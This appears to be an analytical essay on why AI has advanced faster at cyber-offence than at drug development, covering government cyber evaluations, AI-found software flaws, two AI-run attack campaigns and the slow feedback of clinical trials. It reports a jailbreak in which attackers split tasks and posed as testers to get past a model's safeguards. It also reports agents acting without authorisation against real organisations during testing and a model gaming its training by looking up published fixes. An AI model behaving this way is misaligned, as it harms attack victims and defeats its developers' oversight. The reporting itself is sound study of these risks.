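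GPT-6 Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger set of 898 flaws. The benchmark's designers estimate that a full exploit is possible for only 60 to 70% of the flaws, so if OpenAI used the same version of the test, the model solved about two thirds of those that can be exploited. Ranges avoid some of the problems of published benchmarks, since a model cannot have read the solution to a network that AISI has just built.

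### How far behind open-weight models are

A company can restrict who uses a closed model, which runs on its own computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, then run and modify the model. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The delay between the best closed models and comparable open ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes widely available without controls.

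AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put this delay at 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a delay of 4 to 7 months means open models can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best closed models can handle.

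The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It did not complete the range The Last Ones, getting only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the even older Sonnet 4.5 in the range. Open models may therefore be further behind at long attacks than at single skills, though AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

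The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run in a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model also got less far, which makes its low cost less impressive. But on short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Refusals hardly hindered AISI's tests of either open model.

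AISI compared these open models with closed models from before the April 2026 jump, and it warns that the delay does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. If open models took 4 to 7 months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, they would do so between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects open models with comparable hacking ability sometime in 2027.

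## AI in real attacks and real software flaws

AISI's ranges have no security staff or real victims, so they cannot show how far AI has changed security outside the laboratory. Direct evidence comes from flaws that AI finds in software people use, attacks in which AI does much of the work, and changes in the total number of attacks or the losses they cause. There is plenty of evidence about flaws, detailed evidence about a few attacks, and weak evidence about total attacks and losses.

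### Flaws in widely used software

A headline number of "vulnerabilities found" may include AI reports that turn out not to be flaws, as well as flaws that a person has confirmed but judged too minor to help an attacker. A severe flaw stays dangerous until the software's maker writes a fix and users install it.

Google's AI agent Big Sleep produced a few clear early results. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, before the faulty version reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. A month later it announced 20 more flaws in open-source programs such as FFmpeg, which processes video. According to Google, a human expert checked each report before sending it, but the agent found and reproduced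 every flaw by itself. These discoveries already belong on the third rung of the ladder of evidence.

The numbers became far larger in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that members found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found about 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and outside security firms checked some of the results:

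| Anthropic's open-source findings, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated to be of high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Assessed by outside firms | 1,752 |
| Of those, confirmed as real flaws | about 1,590 (90.6%) |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | about 1,090 (62.4%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers by 22 May | 1,596 |
| Known to be fixed by 22 May | 97 |

About one in ten of the assessed findings was wrong, and more than a quarter were real but less serious than "high". If the same shares hold for all 6,202 findings, a few weeks' work produced about 3,900 severe ones.

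Maintainers had fixed only 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called this "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. Publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the flaws are as serious as Anthropic believes.

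Anthropic's public ledger has since grown much faster than the number of fixes. The table combines two analyses by the security company VulnCheck. I calculated the September total from the number of findings added later and rounded it.

| Status in Anthropic's ledger | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | about 26,000 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
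| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes that the project burdens maintainers with findings of little value. Nearly 38,000 findings had led to only 217 fixes, but most of the findings had not reached anyone who could fix them. In September, VulnCheck calculated that 9.8% had reached a maintainer. The first bottleneck is human checking, because people still had to check each finding and coordinate its disclosure. The second is repair, as maintainers had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings that they had received and that Anthropic had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

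VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its assessed findings are real, and asks how the company treats duplicates and withdrawals. A duplicate report can describe a real flaw without adding a new one. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, a much higher rejection rate than Anthropic's overall figure implies, perhaps because few real flaws remain in such heavily checked software.

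By 9 November VulnCheck had found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that credited Anthropic. They made up about 0.5% of the year's CVEs, and VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442. The share understates AI's contribution because it leaves out flaws found with other companies' models and flaws that software makers found with Claude but did not credit to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that members such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. That is more than three times the number in the ledger, and the omission probably explains the gap.

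Software makers' releases are better evidence, because companies do not usually write and test fixes for flaws that do not exist. In its May update, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing for some time. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. The Linux figure should be treated with some caution, because since 2024 the project has given a CVE to almost any bug that could affect security.

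Epoch AI counted only high and critical flaws at 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but Glasswing's extra funding may explain part of the rise. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new type of flaw.

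Other companies' models have also found old flaws. In the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here*, Wilson (2026) reports that American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind 70% of websites. Nobody had noticed the flaws for more than a decade.

Repairing software this quickly has its own risks. In November 2026, outages blocked access to Microsoft email in 70 countries and grounded all air traffic in the United States. US officials blamed the rush to install updates, according to Wilson. AI's success at finding flaws seems to have contributed to these outages, but they would not appear in a count of attacks because no attacker caused them.

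### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. A company can repair a faulty program, but everyone who relies on an algorithm that is too weak has to replace it.

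The US standards agency NIST has already published replacements, called "post-quantum" algorithms, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics that does not have the newly found weaknesses. The companies reported their findings to the US government, which referred to them on 2 December when it urged organisations to switch sooner. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported that call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own switch in several years' time but now aim for the first half of 2027.

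They have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, how much easier an attack becomes, or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also withholding their methods. They have not explained how much of the work the models did, so the announcement does not establish that AI found the weaknesses by itself.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that the NCSC, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both companies and the NCSC see no immediate threat to the public. This is strong evidence of a real weakness but not of a practical attack, because an algorithm can become easier to break in theory and still be much too hard for any computer to break.

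The announcement goes further than Anthropic's results from July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use. Anthropic described both attacks publicly, so other cryptographers could examine them. Outsiders have to rely on the companies and governments that have seen the December findings.

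### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes the first well-known attack run largely by AI. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

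The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests. Claude then explored networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, at a pace no human team could match. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. They also decided what to steal.

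Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points per campaign. It could see how the attackers used Claude, which is much better evidence than the traces a victim finds. But Anthropic didn't publish how it calculated the percentage, which depends heavily on what counts as work. Choosing a target may take a person one minute but matter more than a thousand automated commands. Outside researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details they needed to look for the same attack elsewhere. China denied involvement.

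Claude's mistakes limited its usefulness to the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so they had to check its results. Its successors are much better at hacking, so the campaign is a poor guide to what such a group could do now.

### The print-server campaign of 2026

The second case involved far more victims and a model that its maker could not switch off. PaperCut, whose software manages printing at many schools and businesses, published a warning about security flaws on 27 August 2026. Four days later, according to the security company GreyNoise, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began using AI to develop exploits for them. The attacker got into a real organisation's server in just under four hours and took full control of its network about two hours later.

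The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Almost half of the servers were in the education sector, probably because many schools use PaperCut.

GreyNoise had evidence of AI's role besides this speed. It runs sensors that attract attackers, and had been tracking one of this attacker's servers since early July. Its account includes events on the attacker's side, such as the creation of a workspace and the software's request for permission to continue. It also found that the agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are open-weight and cheap, so safeguards at American companies could not have stopped the attacker from using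 one.

People still made important decisions. The attacker set up the computers, directed the agents and gave them a list of 28 countries to avoid, which was left over from earlier campaigns. The agents did not follow the list reliably. According to GreyNoise, 20 of the compromised servers were in eight of the listed countries, including nine in South Africa and one in China. GreyNoise doesn't know why this happened, but the lapses suggest that the attacker did not fully control the agents.

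The attacker gained full control of only 12 organisations' networks, or 3%. The attacker did not immediately follow up every break-in and sometimes waited several days, so this figure does not measure the success rate. When the agents took full control, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. In at least one case, an ordinary defence, a Cloudflare firewall, blocked the attack. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

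The campaign shows how little time organisations may have to install a fix, and that criminals do not need the best model to attack hundreds of organisations. It does not show that AI made a new kind of attack possible, because criminals had broken into organisations through PaperCut's software before. The agents also did not need to discover the flaws, which were already public.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that agents in one set of AISI tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in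 10 of 122 runs, though AISI had allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, and it knew of no resulting harm.

### Total attacks and losses

If AI had made attacks much easier, one might expect more attacks overall. In September 2026, Martin wrote in The Record that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin reported that experts had still not seen one.

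Later that month, Wilson reported in the Financial Times that attacks were at record highs. Wilson's main figures come from Orange Cyberdefense, a security company that tracks cases in which hackers steal data for sale or ransom. The company counted about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 10,000 cases, 41% more than in 2025.

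Most of that increase is consistent with the earlier trend. Orange's count grew by an average of 36% a year between 2020 and 2025. Another year of such growth would have produced about 7,300 cases in nine months. The actual figure is about 3% higher, which could easily be ordinary variation, so the record number of attacks is not clear evidence of an effect from the new models. Orange attributes the long rise to causes such as more professional criminals and cryptocurrencies, which make it easier to collect a ransom. It found that some of this year's attackers may have used AI tools, but that none of the attacks were automated hacks run by AI.

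The British government's count of serious cyber incidents also more than doubled before the most capable models arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) reports that the NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The 2025 count ended before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign and seven months before Mythos Preview, so a similar jump in 2026 would not be enough to show that AI was responsible.

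Financial losses are an even noisier measure. Wilson reports that hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, the largest robbery in history. That theft will greatly raise the year's total whether or not the hackers used AI.

The discovery of many more flaws might not lead to many more attacks, partly because many attackers do not need new flaws. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and former hacker, told the Financial Times that criminals mostly use AI for phishing, or tricking people into giving away their passwords. The NCSC says that even hackers linked to states often get in through flaws that already have a fix. Hutchins also suspects that powerful states are saving their best zero-days for later.

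The available totals also provide little evidence about the newest models. Orange's figures stop in September, two months before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and companies restrict the hacking abilities of their best models. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. His agency also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Unlike many promises of cures, that forecast has a date and a fairly clear outcome, although checking it will require evidence that the malware used AI.

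### Why attribution to AI is difficult

Investigators usually start with the commands, files and network traffic records that an attacker leaves behind. These rarely show whether a person or a model wrote the commands. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, which means many AI-assisted attacks will look like ordinary ones. Speed is a clue but not proof, because criminals were using simple automated programs to attack thousands of computers long before language models existed.

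Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75% of them to hostile states. Such a link can show who was responsible without showing whether they used an AI model.

The two documented campaigns were unusual because somebody could observe the attacker's side. Anthropic could examine how its customers used Claude, and GreyNoise was already watching the right server. No company has usage records when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. Other campaigns with the same tools could easily go unnoticed, or investigators could record them as ordinary break-ins.

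Other biases can exaggerate AI's role in attacks. Security companies sell protection against AI-run attacks, and AI companies may benefit when people think their models are powerful, so both have reasons to publicise dramatic cases and overstate AI's share. This affects how much of a known attack people credit to AI, whereas silence from attackers and victims hides entire attacks. The number of documented AI-run attacks is therefore probably lower than the true number, even if some accounts exaggerate what the AI did.

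Orange's finding of no automated AI hacks has the same problem. Orange counts extortion cases, and GreyNoise did not know whether the PaperCut attacker had tried to extort anybody. An AI-run attack can therefore break into hundreds of organisations without adding to Orange's total.

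## Why fast, clear feedback favours cyber-offence

Attackers have used AI agents to break into hundreds of organisations, while the medicines with good trial results came from older, specialised software. A common explanation is that AI improves fastest where attempts cost little, results come quickly, and nobody can dispute whether an attempt worked. Trying an exploit on a test machine meets all three conditions, unlike trying a cancer drug on patients, which meets none.

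In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law". A sudoku takes a while to solve but seconds to check. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train AI on: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the result tracks the real quality of the answer, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. He thinks the speed of such checks is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

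His evidence is partly circular. He notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to mark, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with. The "law" is a plausible rule of thumb that nobody has measured.

### Learning from many attempts

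Feedback matters first in training. Developers teach models tasks like hacking partly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Minerva* (2026), which applies the method to security reports, describes a common version. The model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those that beat the group's average. Each answer gets a weight:

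weight = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an exploit and two work. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a reliable scorer and problems the model can sometimes solve.

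A model also needs an environment to practise in. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says this environment must be "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable", so that the model can start again, make many attempts and get a score for each. Engineers can restore a simulated network to its starting state in moments, but doctors can't do this with a patient. As DeepTech notes, the same person cannot receive two mutually exclusive treatments, so nobody sees what the other one would have done.

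Security also has many ready-made exercises. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a Chinese model, describes a public collection of tens of thousands of software flaws that people have already confirmed. A simple program can check whether the model has reproduced the right flaw, and it gives the same verdict every time at almost no cost. By comparison, the AI-native drug companies in BCG's count had completed ten Phase 2 trials by the end of 2023.

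Training on even a small number of checked examples can make a model better at hacking. Researchers at Monash University and Amazon's cloud company built 658 practice hacking challenges for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). Training on 486 successful runs raised their models' scores by up to 9.9 percentage points on three benchmarks.

Software tests can also reward the wrong thing. The MiMo developers found that their model sometimes looked up a program's published fix online instead of working it out. They blocked its access to such fixes and used another AI agent to search for more loopholes. They could find and close these loopholes during a single training project, whereas a drug company may not discover until Phase 2 trials, years later, that a laboratory test was misleading.

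Feedback also matters when people use a finished model. An agent can run an exploit, read the error message, change the code and try again within minutes. In the print-server campaign, the attacker controlled a real server less than four hours after starting work on the exploits.

### Why defenders get a weaker signal

Defenders can use the same models, but Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, doubts that they can benefit as much. Martin reports that Chismon's September 2026 blog post cites security researcher Halvar Flake's idea that attackers face purely technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker can tell at once whether an exploit works or whether malware "calls home", but defenders often have no clear point of success. If a company blocks a suspicious connection and nothing else happens, it may have stopped an attack or cut off a customer.

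Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attack that goes wrong usually just fails, but defenders work on live systems, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. US officials blamed outages in November 2026 on rushed updates, which suggests his concern is justified.

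His argument is strongest for decisions about live networks, because other defensive work does give clear feedback. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training a model to repair bugs, using tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. *Minerva* trained models to label attackers' methods and other details in security reports, which a program can mark because the correct labels are known. AI may therefore learn to write a fix about as easily as to exploit the flaw, but installing the fix safely in thousands of organisations is harder to practise. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks. Chismon says that making such agents safe enough to act by themselves is still an unsolved problem.

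### A software test and a cancer treatment

The table compares an attempt to exploit a copy of some software with an attempt to treat cancer in a late-stage trial. The software costs are from AISI's tests, which range from single short tasks to whole simulated networks.

| | Exploit tried on a copy of the software | Cancer drug tried in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | Seconds for one try, hours for a whole simulated network | Often two years or more for recurrence, longer for survival |
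| Cost per attempt | From under a dollar to a few hundred dollars | About $20 million for an average Phase 3 trial |
| Ambiguity | Low: the exploit usually works or fails | High: some patients do well or badly whatever they take |
| Harm from failure | A crashed program that someone can restart | Side effects, or time lost on a useless treatment |
| Permission needed | None on one's own computer | A regulator, an ethics committee and each patient |

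The time difference matters most when each attempt depends on the result of the last one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's hardest network was 15.4 hours per run, and at that rate someone could make about 570 attempts in a year, one after another. If each attempt were a two-year trial, they could make five in a decade.

The software column describes practice attacks. A failed attack on a real company may alert its staff, but attackers can often get the same software as their victims and rehearse in private. Drug developers have no copy of a human body to practise on.

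### Why medicine's quick tests mislead

Medicine has faster tests, in cells and animals, but their results often don't hold up. The review *Managing risks in drug discovery* cites an attempt to reproduce the main findings of 53 landmark cancer studies, which succeeded for only six. Another group found major conflicts with the published data in more than two thirds of 57 drug projects. The review warns that "reproducible" has no precise definition, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

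A result can also be repeatable in mice but fail to hold in people. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised human trials. An AI system trained to do well in animal tests could learn to find treatments that work in mice but not in people.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that this problem explains why new drugs became more expensive to develop even as research tools improved. Chemists in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as in the early 1980s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

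Their answer centres on predictive validity, which means how well a test ranks candidates in the order of their true benefit to people. They express it as a correlation. At 1, the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 it is no better than drawing lots. In one example, a tenth of all candidates would succeed in people, and each test passes only the top-scoring tenth. A candidate must pass every test in the series:

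| Correlation of each test with success in people | Tests in a row | Candidates screened per good one found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 739 |

One very good test finds more good candidates than three mediocre ones, with a fifth of the screening. When four tests each have a correlation of 0.3, more than half of the candidates that pass all of them are still failures, compared with 9% when the correlation is 0.9.

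Scannell and Bosley find that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates screened. For example, suppose that 1 in 100 candidates would succeed in people, and that a laboratory picks the best of every 100 using a test with a correlation of 0.5. Under their model, about 13% of its picks will succeed. If the laboratory switches to a faster test with a correlation of 0.4 and picks the best of every 1,000, its success rate rises only to about 14%, despite ten times as much screening.

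Drug researchers would struggle to notice such a change. Few candidates ever reach patients, so nobody can measure most of these correlations well, and Scannell and Bosley think many people in the field would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise. They also suggest that the best laboratory models have fallen out of use, because a model that predicts well leads to good drugs, which leave less reason to study the disease. Researchers are then left with the diseases that have poor models. This is a hypothesis, and the calculations assume bell-shaped distributions, though other shapes often gave similar results. If they are right, AI that designs more molecules will help much less than AI that predicts more accurately what happens in people.

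### Tumours that change during treatment

Cancer makes prediction harder still, because tumours vary and change. DeepTech points out that a biopsy samples one part of a tumour at one moment and can miss the cells that will later spread or resist treatment. The immune system can also kill the cells it recognises most easily and leave those it detects less easily.

Drug resistance can make early feedback misleading. A tumour might have a billion cells, of which one in a million is resistant to a drug. The drug would kill all the others and leave 1,000 cells, too few for a scan to detect, so the treatment would look like a complete success. If those cells doubled once a month, the tumour would be back to its original size in 20 months. Real tumours are more complicated, but the example shows why doctors wait years before they speak of a cure.

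AI can learn from the records of past patients, but fewer of these records are useful than the size of the archives suggests. Once researchers divide patients by cancer type, mutations, earlier treatment and age, some groups contain only a few people. These are often the patients for whom doctors most need advice tailored to the individual. A new drug also changes which cells survive, so patterns from patients who received older treatments may no longer hold.

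Computer networks vary, and defenders change them. But copies of the same program with the same settings usually behave alike, so an exploit that works on one will often work on thousands. If a company has patched the flaw, the attacker finds out almost immediately.

### One success in many attempts

An attacker can fail almost every time and still get what they want. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

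1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker with a 1% success rate needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and one with a 5% success rate needs 59. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168, and at that price 59 attempts would cost about $10,000. Real attempts are not fully independent, because one good defence may stop them all and repeated failures may alert the victim. Attackers can partly get around this by trying many organisations instead of one.

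The same formula works against a drug developer. If a drug seriously harms 1 in 100 patients, researchers have to treat about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing that harm at least once. In the rentosertib trial, 54 people took the drug, so the chance of seeing a harm that common was only about 42%. A drug must help patients on average and harm few of them, so a spectacular result in one patient cannot make up for poor results in the rest.

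A drug company, like an attacker, is looking for one success among many attempts. It can discard thousands of molecules and profit from a single good one. But an attacker knows at once which attempt worked, whereas the company has to pay for years of trials to find out.

### Testing the explanation on other sciences

If feedback matters this much, AI should also do well in other fields where answers are easy to check. Mathematics is a good test, because it needs no laboratory and people can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. Roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it, and OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according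 to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger result, which needs no outside force acting on the fluid. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, on the same day. He worked with Claude, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

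A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent program accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in under four minutes. People still had to check that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not need to understand the proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that understanding the argument will take some time.

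These proofs are good evidence that AI can make real discoveries where results are easy to check, but weaker evidence that feedback from the checker guided the search. In OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution after 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. The agents must therefore have judged much of their own reasoning before the final check. Practice on easier, checkable problems may have taught them to do this, but it also helped that they didn't need a laboratory.

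Protein binding falls in between. A laboratory can tell within days or weeks whether a designed protein attaches to its target, which allows several rounds of improvement in a year. Claude's designs succeeded about a quarter of the time, though binding is only the first step towards a drug. The order of progress across these fields fits the explanation, but there are too few fields to prove it.

Breast screening fits this pattern less well. Software developers had large archives of scans with known outcomes, yet in 2021 almost all the programs in the *BMJ* review were still less accurate than a single radiologist. Good feedback evidently doesn't guarantee quick success. Wei's rule allows for this because it applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve", but that condition also makes the rule hard to disprove, since any failure could mean that the task was not yet solvable.

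Comparing different hacking skills also helps test the feedback explanation, since the models and the companies' budgets are the same. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, which a computer can check, but not in finding flaws, where people often have to judge whether a report matters. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evading detection. Attackers often cannot tell whether anybody has noticed them, so evasion should be harder to learn from experience. Both results fit the feedback explanation, but each comes from a single evaluator, and the tests may simply differ in difficulty.

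### Rival explanations

AI may be further ahead in hacking than in medicine because AI companies invested so heavily in coding. Programmers are valuable customers, the companies need code themselves, and a model that understands software well can also find ways to break it. The MiMo developers, for example, put substantial effort into building coding tasks, some based on everyday requests from their own employees. On this view, medicine is behind partly because fewer people have tried to train general-purpose models for it.

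Investment probably explains part of the difference, but it is hard to separate from feedback. Companies invest in coding tasks partly because a computer can score them cheaply. The 486 training runs from the hacking challenges also show that a small investment can produce gains when the feedback is clear, although those models had already learned to code. In medicine, large investments have not produced equally fast progress. Isomorphic Labs has raised $5 billion but had not begun a human trial by early December 2026. More money could pay for more trials at once, but it cannot shorten a two-year follow-up.

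People also judge the two fields by different standards. They consider a model a dangerous hacker if it can complete an attack on a simulated network, but designing a molecule that binds its target in the laboratory isn't enough to show that a model can develop drugs. Medicine would already have many examples of success if laboratory results were enough. Applying medicine's standard to cyber-offence would require a trial comparing attackers with and without AI across hundreds of defended companies, and nobody has published one.

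The different standards make the gap look larger than it is, but part of it is real. Among real-world results, the print-server campaign is direct evidence of what AI agents can do, while the successful drug trials provide little evidence about frontier models. Medicine's standard is also high partly because its feedback is poor, since only large trials can separate a drug's effect from chance.

### Why harm has not kept pace

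Feedback explains how models can become good at hacking, but not why recorded harm has not risen at the same rate. Orange's count of extortion cases has stayed close to its earlier trend. If criminals needed only attempts that took little time or money, attacks should have jumped soon after the models improved.

One possible reason is that many criminals could already break in using stolen passwords and old flaws, so getting in was not their main obstacle. They also have to find a victim who will pay, negotiate a ransom and move the money without getting caught. These steps depend on other people and can take weeks, so AI agents cannot practise them as easily as they can practise using an exploit. The print-server attacker sometimes took days to follow up a break-in. Limits on the best models and gaps in the attack counts may also explain part of the difference.

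## How far AI can shorten drug development

Drug development has slow steps because it depends on other people, as extortion does, and because diseases take time to get better or worse. AI can speed up much of the remaining work, but the slow steps limit how much it can shorten a whole programme.

### Speeding up part of a process

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use a simple formula:

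total time = (time AI can compress ÷ speed-up) + time it cannot compress

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 5 before human trials begin and 7 after. If AI makes the work before trials ten times as fast, that work takes six months and the total falls to 7.5 years. If AI makes it instant, the total is still 7 years. The table shows what would happen if the trials also went twice as fast.

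| Work before human trials | Trials and review at today's speed | Trials and review twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 12 years | 8.5 years |
| Twice as fast | 9.5 years | 6 years |
| Ten times as fast | 7.5 years | 4 years |
| Instant | 7 years | 3.5 years |

Seven years is a fairly optimistic figure for the second part. *Breast cancer drugs* reports that the median time between the application to start human trials and approval was 7.8 years for breast cancer drugs and 6.9 years for other cancer drugs. For drugs in general, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives about 10.5 years, based on data from 2011 to 2020.

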